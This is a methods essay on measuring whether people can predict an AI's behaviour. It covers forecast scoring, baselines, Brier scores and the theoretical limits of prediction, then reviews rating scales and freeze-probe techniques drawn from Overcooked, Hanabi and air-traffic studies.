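The simplest way to score a prediction is to compare it with what the AI did. If the AI picks its actions partly at random, luck affects the score. Suppose an AI cook goes left seven times in ten from a given position. A participant who knows this and predicts "left" will still be wrong three times in ten, and on a single trial may score worse than someone who predicts "right" out of ignorance.

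The alternative is to restore the same state many times, run the AI from it and record how often it takes each action. If the AI takes an action 70 percent of the time, a researcher could estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points with 100 runs, and about three with 1,000. For agents like those in Overcooked, whose policy assigns a probability to each action, the researcher can read the probabilities directly. Either method shows which answer was best, regardless of what the AI did during the session. Researchers still need the log to measure whether people were ready for what occurred.

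Reruns become harder when the AI reacts to the person. A participant who expects the cook to go left may step aside, and the cook then goes left because the way is clear. If the participant had stayed put, the cook might have gone right. This hardly matters for a single step, since the cook chooses based on the current state of the kitchen. To rerun five steps, however, the researcher needs a stand-in for the person. The researcher can replay the person's recorded moves, but these may make no sense once the cook has done something different. A cleaner method is to put the condition into the question, as in "If you stay where you are, which way will it go?", and rerun the AI with a partner who stays there.

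Forecasts of success also depend on the definition of success. Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched at least three of ten answers people had given. They also paired some photographs with irrelevant questions, such as what the people are doing in a picture that may contain no people. No answer to such a question is correct, so nobody can forecast success on it. But the system still produces one of its 1,000 answers, and people can try to predict which one.

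### Baselines

A score means little until it is compared with what someone could get without understanding the AI. Chance is the lowest such baseline, and it is often too easy to beat. With 1,000 possible answers, random guessing is right 0.1 percent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants predicted the exact answer 24.81 percent of the time in a larger set of photographs and questions. That is far above 0.1 percent, but always guessing "yes", the system's most common answer, would have scored 15.79 percent.

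Always predicting the most common outcome is a stricter baseline, although it can hide what people really know. The participants who predicted success or failure on this larger set were right 59.88 percent of the time, slightly less than the 61.52 percent they would have got by always predicting success. They were too optimistic, expecting success in about 75 percent of cases. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, so that always predicting success scored 50 percent, people scored 54.24 percent. They had some ability to tell hard cases from easy ones, but their optimism lowered their accuracy by more than this ability raised it.

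For an AI that moves around, another simple rule to try is predicting that it will do the same as last time. To check whether their program had merely exploited repetition, Jha and colleagues correlated its accuracy with how often a character repeated an action (0.06) or returned to an earlier state (0.30). They describe both correlations as extremely low, which seems fair for the first, but 0.30 is usually called moderate.

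Researchers most easily overlook the baseline of what the participant would do in the AI's place. Suppose an AI and a participant would make the same choice in 32 of 40 cases. A participant who always forecasts their own choice scores 80 percent without having learned anything about the AI, and misses all eight cases where its behaviour would surprise them. To detect this, researchers can record what participants would choose themselves before they see the AI at work, and score those choices as if they were forecasts. Accuracy on the cases where the AI and the participant differ is then more informative than overall accuracy.

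People asked to predict a model's verdicts may rely on their own judgement even when told not to. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants saw 20 reviews with a model's verdicts and then predicted its verdicts on ten more. The researchers warned them several times to simulate the model and not to apply their own criteria. Participants' predictions were already highly accurate before they saw any explanation of the model. They may have learned how the model judged reviews from the 20 examples, or their own sense of what makes a review odd may have matched the model's, and the score alone cannot show which. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the same difficulty about studies of explanations, since it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation and not their general knowledge.

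Hase and Bansal dealt with this through their choice of cases. Their models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers made sure that the model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a participant who just worked out the true answer would score 50 percent. They also made sure that the model's output changed for half of the edited inputs. This makes the score a better measure of understanding but a worse guide to how accurately people would predict the model in everyday use. The models were right on more than 80 percent of ordinary cases, so someone who always predicted the true answer would also be right on more than 80 percent of them.

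The relevant baseline for measuring whether an explanation helps is the same forecaster without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test with two phases. The forecaster sees the same original case, answer and new question in both, but gets the explanation only in the second. The result can depend on the forecaster. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of varying strength as forecasters. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak forecasters but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A study with only one of these forecasters could have found that the explanations helped or that they misled, depending on which forecaster it used.

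### The share of achievable gain

In an invented example, an AI cook can take a left or a right route to the counter. In 30 of 40 situations the left route is clear, and the cook takes it 26 times on average. In the other ten, someone is blocking the left route, and the cook still takes it twice on average. Someone who always predicts "left" is therefore correct 28 times in 40, or 70 percent. The best possible forecaster predicts "left" when the left route is clear and "right" when it is blocked, and is correct 26 + 8 = 34 times, or 85 percent. The remaining errors come from randomness in the cook's choices, which nobody can predict.

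A participant gets 31 of the 40 right, or 77.5 percent. The useful comparison is between what they gained over the baseline and what anyone could have gained:

(0.775 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.5

The participant has made half of the achievable gain over the baseline. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means that no forecaster could do better, and a negative score means that the participant would have done better by always saying "left". The score depends on which baseline the researcher picks. If the baseline is the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, the same participant scores 0.79.

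Economists use this ratio to judge theories of human behaviour. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls it completeness and calculates it from errors instead of correct answers, which gives the same result. An earlier paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), explains that the ratio is useful because the best achievable accuracy varies so much between problems that the same raw score can be excellent in one and poor in another. It adds that this ceiling depends on the information available. A forecaster who has only a stock's past prices faces a low ceiling, because they are a small part of what may determine its future price. In the kitchen example, a participant whose screen did not show whether the left route was blocked could not have scored more than 70 percent on average.

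Ignoring the ceiling, the highest score any forecaster could reach, can make two AIs look equally well understood when they are not. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other language models, not people, then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy from the explanation by the gap between accuracy without it and 100 percent. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and gemma-3-27B-it, scored 35.6 and 34.9 percent. The researchers also asked these two models the same questions repeatedly. Because the answers varied, they found that no forecaster could have scored more than 77.8 percent for Qwen or 91.0 percent for gemma. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 46 percent for Qwen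 and 38 percent for gemma, so Qwen's explanations produced a larger share of the possible gain.

### How many forecasts are enough

The participant's score of 31 out of 40 is based on a small sample, so it only estimates their ability. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.775 × 0.225 / 40), or about 0.066. Extending 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval from about 64.6 to 90.4 percent. This includes both the 85 percent ceiling and the 70 percent baseline, so the result is compatible with a participant who has learned nothing beyond "it usually goes left". As a share of achievable gain, the interval runs from −0.36 to 1.36, which is too wide to show how well this person understands the cook.

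With about 120 forecasts and the same 77.5 percent accuracy, the bottom of the interval would just reach the baseline. But a participant whose true accuracy was 77.5 percent would score lower than that about half the time, so a study of that size would often fail to distinguish them from the baseline. The researcher would need around 280 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of doing so. Few people would answer that many questions, and those who did would probably learn more about the AI as they answered.

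Averaging over people is more practical. Suppose 20 participants each make 40 forecasts, average 77.5 percent correct, and differ from one another with a standard deviation of eight points. The confidence interval for the average is then about 74 to 81 percent, entirely above the baseline. This shows that the group has learned something, but not which members have. The 800 answers are not independent observations, because answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If everyone saw the same 40 situations, the result may also depend on which situations the researcher chose. Hase and Bansal accounted for both problems by resampling people and cases to calculate their intervals. Even with 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions, their margins on the effects of individual explanations ranged from about 8 to 13 percentage points.

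### Forecasts given as probabilities

A participant who correctly predicts "left" may be almost certain or nearly undecided, and a single choice doesn't show which. In one experiment in *Theory of Minds* (2019), people predicted what each of three hunters in a game would do next by choosing one action for each. The researchers averaged the choices to get a distribution over actions. Such a distribution shows how much people agree, not how confident they are. If every participant thought a move was 60 percent likely, all of them would choose it and the distribution would show 100 percent.

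The alternative is to have people give a probability and to mark it with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The researcher averages these costs over all the forecasts. (With more than two possible outcomes, the usual version adds up the squared differences for all of them. Applied to two outcomes, it doubles these figures, so a study should say which version it uses.)

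Because the error is squared, people can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecast of 0.8 gets an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for an exaggerated forecast of 1 and 0.25 for a hedged forecast of 0.5. The score therefore rewards people both for telling likely events from unlikely ones and for calibration, the match between their confidence and how often they are right.

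The share of achievable gain can be used here as well. In the kitchen example, always giving "left" a probability of 0.70 results in an average penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who knew the true odds, 0.87 with the route clear and 0.20 with it blocked, would have an average penalty of about 0.127. A participant with an average penalty of 0.17 would have achieved (0.21 − 0.17) / (0.21 − 0.127), or about 0.48, of the possible improvement. A researcher who has rerun the AI and knows how often it makes each choice can compare the forecast with those frequencies instead of with a single outcome, which removes most of the luck.

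Asking for probabilities also helps with a dispute over whether participants should be able to decline to answer. The definition of simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows for cases where the observer cannot infer what the model would do. Hase and Bansal made people answer every question, arguing that scoring only the cases people felt able to answer would favour explanations that are precise but apply to very few cases. With probabilities, participants who don't know can answer "50 percent" on a two-way question, and the case is still scored.

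### What observation cannot settle

All of these scores assume that somebody could have known the answer. But when the AI's surroundings change, even an observer who has seen everything it has done so far may be unable to know it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out mathematically how much such an observer can conclude.

They assume that the AI behaves as if it had a model of how its world works, and that it chooses the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the decisions, their circumstances and their results, but not the model. Usually several models fit everything the observer has seen.

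The AI is weakly predictable in a changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because that decision would not be the best choice under any model that fits. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions. It would also suit a different kind of test question, such as "Which of these will it definitely not do?"

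Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of them have blood pressure at a certain level. At that level, A works for both kinds and B for one. Then all patients start taking a separate drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond to A or B at that level. In one model that fits the records, A would work for 80 percent of all patients and B for 20 percent. In another, A would work for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. An AI that had learned the first model would choose A and one that had learned the second would choose B, even though they would have behaved identically before patients started taking the separate drug.

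To rule out B, the observer has to show that A at its worst beats B at its best. At worst, A helps none of the three unobserved kinds of patient and works for 40 percent overall. At best, B helps all three and works for 80 percent. So the AI might still choose B, and by the same reasoning it might choose A. The observer could rule out B if the new condition had already been common. Suppose 90 percent of patients had that blood pressure from the start, and that the patients in this group whom A helped made up 80 percent of all patients, while those whom B helped made up 20 percent. Then A would work for at least 80 percent after the change and B for at most 30, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A.

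Bellot and colleagues prove that when the AI learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded. Watching the AI in several environments helps, and data on the new environment can help too. Prediction is harder if the AI's beliefs are only roughly correct, because more decisions remain possible. If the AI's goal may be unrelated to the results the observer measures, the observer can learn nothing from its past behaviour about what it will do in the new environment.

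The theorems concern certainty, but a forecaster can do better than chance without it. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 63 percent of the outputs for edited inputs before they saw any explanations, when guessing would have given 50. People can judge one model of the AI more plausible than another, even if both fit the evidence. The proofs still affect how a researcher should set the ceiling on scores. Even if the AI chooses A every time the researcher runs it in the changed environment, the ceiling may be far below 100 percent for a participant who has only watched it in the old environment. A wrong answer from that participant doesn't necessarily mean that they were inattentive or misunderstood what they saw.

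Some questions about an AI's dispositions cannot be answered from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if, by its own model, a decision would turn out equally well for a person had they belonged to a different group. They prove that an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it comes close to being fair. A researcher who asked participants whether an AI intends to be fair could not score their answers using the AI's decisions.

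## Asking people whether they can predict the AI

The easiest way to find out whether people can predict an AI is to ask them. Researchers usually do this with a rating scale after the work is over, so the answers measure perceived predictability. The Overcooked experiment by Wang and colleagues shows what such a rating can detect and which questions it leaves unanswered.

### Showing players the AI's next moves

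Wang and colleagues recruited 87 people, mostly online, and divided them into three groups. The first group saw the trained network's forecasts, with arrows and icons showing where the AI cook was likely to be over its next three actions. The second saw random forecasts drawn in the same way and did not know they were random. The third saw no forecasts. The random forecasts let the researchers check whether players benefited from what the arrows and icons showed or merely from having something extra to look at.

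After a tutorial, everyone played one game with each of two AI agents in each of five kitchens, ten games in all. One agent had trained with copies of itself (self-play) and was skilled but self-centred. The other had trained with partners at several levels of skill (fictitious co-play) and was more cooperative. The researchers discarded about 1 percent of the games as clearly broken and analysed the remaining 860.

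Scores included partial credit for soups still in progress at the end of a game. In four of the five kitchens, teams with real forecasts scored significantly higher than teams with no forecasts. Random forecasts brought no improvement. Teams with the co-play agent scored higher overall than teams with the self-play agent. Real forecasts still helped the co-play teams, so the display was useful even with a partner that was already fairly easy to work with.

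The table shows how often the network correctly predicted a single action in games with people.

| Kitchen | Main feature | Accuracy, self-play agent | Accuracy, co-play agent | Higher scores with real forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Little room to pass | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | Players must agree on routes and tasks | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | Easier to coordinate, but conflicts cost more | 66% | 77% | Yes |
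| Matrix | Several workable plans | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | Large, with an obvious division of labour | 78% | 83% | No |

Forecasts helped even when they were not very accurate. With the self-play agent in Matrix, all three arrows would have been right only about 22 percent of the time if the network's errors were independent (0.6³). Players still scored higher with the arrows, possibly because one or two correct ones were often enough to show which way the cook was going.

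Accurate forecasts were not always useful either. Forecasts in the Clear Division kitchen were the second most accurate for both agents, but they brought no gain. Wang and colleagues watched the recordings and found that in most teams one cook filled the pots at the top while the other served the soup. Their routes hardly crossed, so neither needed to know the other's next step. This explanation is sensible, but practice could also explain the result. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, with Clear Division last, so each player had already played eight games and may have needed less help. Varying the order would have separated the two explanations.

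### What the rating could and could not detect

After each game, players used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their satisfaction with the AI teammate, their satisfaction with any forecasts they had, and the efficiency of the cooperation. They also answered the question that Wang and colleagues used to measure situational awareness: "To what extent can you predict the intention of your AI teammate?" Players with real forecasts gave significantly higher answers than players with random forecasts or none, and random forecasts made no significant difference.

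The forecasts' content therefore affects the rating. Players may have come to understand the agent better. They may instead have been correctly reporting that they could read the arrows, since a player who sees on the screen that the cook is about to go right can "predict" it without having learned anything about how it behaves. Or their games may have gone better, which made everything about their partner seem clearer.

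There is some evidence against the third explanation. If success had simply put players in a good mood, they should also have been more satisfied with their AI teammate, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that players' impressions of efficiency did not fully reflect the improvement in their scores. Clear Division would have provided a better check because scores did not improve there, so they could not have explained higher predictability ratings with real forecasts. But they analysed the ratings only from the four kitchens where scores had improved.

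The paper's statistics also make the rating results look firmer than they are. Two of the groups together contained about 58 people, but the reported comparisons between two groups have 224 to 226 degrees of freedom, so the analysis must have counted each person's ratings in the four kitchens as separate observations. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.5 (an assumed figure), the true standard error is √(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 1.6, times the one used in the paper. In the test of whether players preferred real to random forecasts, the t value would then fall from 2.33 to about 1.5 for the self-play agent, which is no longer significant, and from 4.16 to about 2.6 for the co-play agent, which still is. The paper reports only p < 0.05 for the predictability rating, so readers cannot make the same correction there.

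### Testing the players as well as the network

The experiment scored the network's forecasts but never asked players to make their own. It therefore cannot show whether players who saw real forecasts understood the agent better than the others or just had better information on the screen.

The missing test would not need much more equipment. The researchers could pause the game at moments when the AI cook has two sensible options, such as when it has picked up an onion and both pots have room. They would ask the player which pot it will use and compare the answer with what it then does. Four such questions per game would give 40 forecasts per player. The arrows should be visible for half of the questions and hidden for the other half, for the following reasons:

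- If players with real forecasts do better than the others only when the arrows are visible, the display informs them but teaches them little about the agent.
- If they also do better when the arrows are hidden, they have learned something they can use without it.
- If they do worse than the group without forecasts when the arrows are hidden, they may have relied on the display instead of watching the cook.

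The third result would be the most worrying in practice, because a display can fail. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with the forecasts to mislead the user, and a player who had learned nothing about the agent would struggle to notice. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a future version might display the agent's current goal instead of its next actions. This would probably help players but make the rating even harder to interpret, since anyone who could read "going to the left pot" could truthfully claim to know the agent's intention.

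### Consistency, understanding and smooth teamwork

Other Overcooked studies have asked people about related qualities. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play one game with each of six AI agents. After each game, the players rated the agent's ability to coordinate, whether it had adapted to them, whether it was consistent and human-like, whether it got in their way, and how frustrating and enjoyable it was. None of these seven items covered the agent's intentions or predictability.

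Zhang and colleagues tested how well their new agent predicted people. They had trained it to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the other cook does, and they worked out which move by its partner these predictions implied. The agent predicted people's moves correctly more often than chance, and did better with people whose games went well. The study did not measure how well people predicted the agent.

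Consistency comes closest to predictability among these items, and it has the advantage that people can rate an agent as consistent without approving of it. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), 25 people played with four agents and rated eight statements about each, including "The AI was consistent in its actions." One player commented that the self-play agent was consistent, in that it was consistently bad. But a consistent agent can still surprise people who have not yet learned its habits.

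A smooth game can also make an AI seem more predictable than it is. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, one player praised the best agent for adapting to their moves as if it could see into the future, which describes how well the agent anticipated the player. If an AI cook always steps aside in time, the player never collides with it and never finds out that they had predicted its move wrongly. The player may therefore rate a very adaptable agent as predictable because their wrong predictions had no noticeable consequences.

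It helps to ask about understanding and teamwork separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, a 130-person study of COLE, their method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Participants rated how well they understood the AI's intentions, how much it contributed to the task and how well they worked together. Li and colleagues note that agents trained to maximise reward tend to settle into deterministic strategies that differ from people's. Such an agent, like the soup-carrying cook that always goes right and then down, even into its partner, could reasonably be rated high for clear intentions and low for teamwork. A single question about how good the partner was would not show this difference.

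Li and colleagues also had each participant rank the new agent against one other for fluency, personal preference and mutual understanding. Participants generally favoured the new agent across the study's subjective measures. The rankings avoid the problem that two people may give different scores to mean the same thing, but they show only which agent a participant placed higher, not whether the participant understood both agents well or neither.

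### Two questionnaires built with Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to play each colour in order, starting with 1. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited number of hints to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Playing three wrong cards ends the game.

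In Hanabi, a hint conveys only a fact, such as "this card is red", but the partner usually gives it for a reason. The partner may want the player to play the card now or to keep it. Because the player has to work out which, Hanabi is a popular test of how well people and AI systems infer each other's intentions.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, used the game to develop two questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how good a partner the AI seemed during joint work. It draws on the same theory of joint activity as Klein and colleagues' list of requirements for automation, which includes mutual predictability. Its 15 statements, written in everyday language, are based on eight published characteristics of a good partner, such as making its intentions visible, responding to guidance and being reliable.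 People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

One of the statements is directly about prediction: "it was predictable how the agent would react in different situations." Another is about whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. The second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, has nine statements about whether the person and the AI were a team and supported each other, but none about prediction.

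Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaires on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based program derived from human play, and a program trained by reinforcement learning. In the second, 182 people checked facts in encyclopedic articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which gave no help with the facts. In the third, 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, using only the cooperativity questionnaire because the planner had too little agency to count as a teammate.

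People's answers to the cooperativity statements were correlated closely enough for the researchers to treat them as measuring one quality. They removed one statement that fitted poorly, about whether the agent realised that the two partners had different approaches. The remaining 14 had an average internal consistency of 0.93 out of 1, where higher values mean that answers to a set of items agree more closely. As the researchers had predicted, the human scored highest, averaging 4.1, followed by the rule-based program at 3.7 and the learned program at 2.4.

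On the predictability statement alone, the human and the rule-based program both averaged 3.7, and the learned program averaged 2.3. People thus found the human more cooperative than the rule-based program but no more predictable, which the total score alone would not show. For the learned program, answers to this statement also agreed less with the rest of the questionnaire than answers to any other statement did. People can evidently distinguish to some extent between a partner they can predict and one they like working with.

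It is less clear how far they distinguish the two. The learned program had trained with only one partner, and such programs tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else. A player who had just lost with it might have called it unpredictable out of annoyance, or because its moves were hard to anticipate. Attig and colleagues also didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had during the games, so that it wouldn't affect how they played, but did tell them before they filled in the questionnaires. Some of the difference between the human and the programs may therefore reflect what people expect of humans and programs in general.

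The validation mostly compared ratings with other ratings. Scores on the cooperativity questionnaire correlated at 0.68 on average with a questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems, and at 0.74 with one about competence. Correlations with warmth and usefulness, which the researchers expected to be weaker, were also above 0.5. Attig and colleagues point out that people answered everything in one sitting, which can inflate such correlations. They recommend that future studies compare the scores with objective measures such as task performance and error rates. A test of whether people can predict the agent's moves would be a natural addition, because it could check their answers to the predictability statement.

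### SART, an older rating scale

Researchers were using ratings to measure situation awareness long before they studied AI teammates. One of the best-known scales is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990 for use with aircrew. In its usual form, people rate ten aspects of a situation from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it is. Four concern the attention the person has available: their alertness, their concentration, how they divide their attention and how much mental capacity they have to spare. The last three concern understanding: the quantity and quality of the information and the person's familiarity with the situation. The researcher adds up each group and combines them:

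SART score = understanding − (demand − supply of attention)

The formula mixes what a person knows with how hard the situation is and how hard they are working. Suppose two players both rate their understanding of an AI cook at a total of 15 and their supply of attention at 18. One works in a quiet kitchen and rates the demands at 8, while the other works in a busy kitchen and rates them at 16. Their scores are 15 − (8 − 18) = 25 and 15 − (16 − 18) = 17, although they claim to understand the AI equally well. A player whose AI partner keeps surprising them may also concentrate harder, which raises their score.

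SART also has no item about predicting what a partner will do. The closest item, instability, concerns whether the situation is likely to change suddenly. A player who realises that the AI cook is about to change course should rate instability highly, but SART counts that rating as a demand, which lowers the player's score. SART can help a designer compare how taxing two cockpits are, but its total is of very little use for studying whether people can predict an AI. The three understanding items would at least be easier to interpret on their own.

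### Common faults in rating questions

Many rating questions don't specify what people should be able to predict. In Wang and colleagues' question, "intention" could mean the cook's next step, its route or the pot it is heading for. A player who always knew the pot but never the route could honestly answer either 2 or 6. Attig and colleagues' phrase "in different situations" leaves each person to decide which ones to consider. One person may recall the start of the game and another the mistake that ended it. Li and colleagues' participants ranked agents by "mutual understanding", which could mean that the person understood the AI, that the AI seemed to understand the person, or both.

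It also matters whether the question is about the person or the AI. Wang and colleagues asked players how well they could predict, so the players were rating themselves. Attig and colleagues found that such self-ratings can fail to reflect what happened. The students' ratings of their own contribution and support in Hanabi averaged between 4.5 and 4.7 with all three partners, while their ratings of the team fell from 4.7 with the human to 2.8 with the learned program. The ratings in Wang and colleagues' study did change with the forecasts, so self-ratings have some value. Asking whether the AI was predictable avoids some of the self-flattery, but makes it easier for people to blame the AI for things they failed to notice.

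A single question also gives a noisy measurement. Attig and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how noisy. If 14 similar statements together have a reliability of 0.93, the standard formula for the length of a test puts the reliability of one of them at

0.93 / (14 − 13 × 0.93) ≈ 0.49

About half of the variation in answers to one statement would then be unrelated to the quality the questionnaire measures. Averaging four such statements would bring the reliability to about 0.79. But adding statements doesn't remove errors that affect all the answers. If losing a game makes people rate everything lower, 14 ratings will agree closely and all be too low.

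People also need something to compare the AI with. Each player in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw only one kind of forecast, so those with random forecasts had never seen good ones. They tended to rate their satisfaction with the forecasts at 3 or 4 out of 7, even though the arrows they saw had nothing to do with the cook's plans. Wang and colleagues think that players chose ratings nearer the middle of the scale because they had no comparison, and that the benefit of real forecasts may have been larger than the ratings suggest.

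Letting each person try several agents solves this problem, but people then judge each agent against the ones before it. One of Sarkar and colleagues' players described an agent simply as worse than an earlier one. Researchers can reduce this effect by randomising the order of the agents, as Sarkar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. Or they can give everyone the same practice partner first, so that all participants start with the same comparison.

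### A better set of questions

The following questions are for a study in which people play Overcooked with an AI cook in a kitchen with two pots. They are suggestions and would need piloting. They could be adapted to other work by replacing the pots with whatever the person has to anticipate.

| Question | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| When the AI cook picked up an onion, how many times out of ten could you have named the pot it would use before it set off? (Guessing would give about five.) | It names one goal and one moment. The note about guessing tells people what a poor result looks like. |
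| When you and the AI cook were about to meet, how many times out of ten could you have said which way it would go? | It asks about routes separately, because people may know the goal and still collide with the cook. |
| How many times in that game did the AI cook do something you did not expect? | It asks for events and not for a judgement of the player's own ability. |
| If the arrows had been switched off, how many times out of ten could you have named the pot? | For studies with a display, it separates knowledge of the agent from reading the screen. |
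| Was this AI cook easier or harder to predict than the one you practised with, or about the same? | It gives everyone the same standard of comparison. |
| Leaving aside whether you could predict it, how good a partner was the AI cook? | It gives people a separate place for their overall opinion, and lets the researcher check whether the other answers merely follow it. |

The first, second and fourth questions produce numbers in the same units as a test score, unlike the familiar scale from 1 to 7. If a player answers "eight out of ten" and then names the correct pot in five cases out of ten, the researcher can see that they overestimated themselves by three cases. The note about guessing has to match the particular kitchen, because "about five" would be misleading if the cook nearly always used the same pot.

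Players can't report unexpected actions they didn't notice, so the least attentive players may report the fewest. A low count therefore doesn't prove that a player can predict the AI well. The count is more useful for comparing agents, provided that the same people have played with each.

Researchers should ask all six questions immediately after the game, before players see their score or learn anything new about their partner. In the pilot, they can also ask people how confident they are in each answer, as Attig and colleagues did. In the Hanabi study, people were least confident about the statement that the agent had put aside its goals in their favour, perhaps because both partners had the same goal and the agent had nothing to put aside. People still rated the statement, and a researcher who saw only the ratings might not have noticed that the question made little sense.

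## Measuring prediction while the work goes on

A player who rates an AI cook after the game has to rely on memory and already knows how the game went. Researchers can avoid both problems by using probes during the game, which are questions with checkable answers, such as which pot the AI cook will use next. They can also look for signs of prediction in what the player does, without asking anything.

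### Freezing the game

Mica Endsley, who wrote the standard definition of situation awareness, also created one of the two most widely studied probe methods, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, hides it and asks the person about the situation at that moment. In an Overcooked study, the procedure could run as follows:

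1. List what the player needs to know. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe a way to do this called goal-directed task analysis. Researchers interview experts about the goals of the job and the decisions each goal involves, then work out what a person must perceive, understand and project to make those decisions. One goal in the kitchen is to keep both pots busy. The player has to decide which pot to fill, so they need to project which one the AI cook is about to fill.
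2. Write questions about those things, with a few fixed answers to choose from, only one of which is right.
3. Pause the game at moments the player cannot foresee. Many random moments make for trivial questions, so it helps to pick mostly from moments when the AI cook has two sensible options. A few other pauses should be mixed in, or players will learn that a pause means a choice is coming.
4. Hide the kitchen, along with any display of the AI's plans.
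5. Ask a few of the questions in random order, then let the game continue.
6. Score the answers against the game's log, separately for each level of awareness.

The probes below would suit a kitchen with two pots. The two-second forecast covers ten steps of the game at the speed Wang and colleagues used.

| Level | Probe | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | What is the AI cook holding: nothing, an onion, a dish or soup? | The state of the game at the pause |
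| 1, perception | Mark the AI cook's position on this empty map of the kitchen. | The state of the game at the pause |
| 2, comprehension | What does the pot nearest the AI cook need next: more onions, more time or a dish? | The state of the game at the pause |
| 2, comprehension | Are you standing on the AI cook's shortest route to the serving counter? | The state of the game and the map |
| 3, projection | Which pot will the AI cook put its onion in? | The log after the game resumes, or reruns |
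| 3, projection | If you stay where you are, which of these four squares will the AI cook be on in two seconds? | Reruns from the pause with a player who stays still |

If the AI cook is a trained network with no readable plan, the researcher can score answers to "What is the AI cook trying to do?" only by what the cook does afterwards. The question is therefore about projection, although it may seem to belong to level 2.

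Projection questions are easier to score here than in most SAGAT studies, because the researcher can rerun the AI from the pause and see what it does. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide that covers air traffic control, recommends comparing most answers with the simulator's database, but says that questions about the future need an experienced observer at each stop to judge what someone with perfect knowledge of the situation would expect. Reruns also deal with a side effect of the pause. A player who has spent ten seconds thinking about which pot the AI cook will use may play differently when the game resumes, and the cook may respond to that.

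### Asking while the game continues

Francis Durso and colleagues proposed an alternative in 1995, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the work continues and the display stays visible. The person gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when they have a moment, and then answers it. The time they take to answer correctly measures their awareness, and the time they take to accept gives some idea of how busy they are.

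The reasoning is that people do not need to memorise what they can look up. A controller does not have to remember an aircraft's call sign, but should know where on the screen to find it. Controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them, but they are presumably still aware of the traffic they control.

This argument applies less well to projection, because the screen does not show what the AI will do next. A player who is asked which pot the cook will use can look at the kitchen for clues, but still has to make the forecast. The response time shows roughly whether they had already made it. But if the cook heads for a pot after two seconds and the player answers after three, the player may have just watched where it went. Researchers therefore have to discard answers that came after the AI's choice became visible, or count them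 as failures to predict in time.

Live questions also take up too much of a fast game. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had air traffic controllers answer SPAM questions by telephone. The controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. That total of about fourteen seconds is little in a half-hour of air traffic but more than a sixth of an 80-second game of Overcooked. Freezing the task therefore seems better for quick joint work, though a live question should do less harm when an AI takes minutes over each task.

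### Present and future

Durso and colleagues compared SAGAT and SPAM with 12 experienced controllers. Each method had its own simulated traffic session with six questions, three about the present ("Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?") and three about whether two aircraft would later come into conflict. The researchers measured efficiency by counting the control actions remaining when the session ended.

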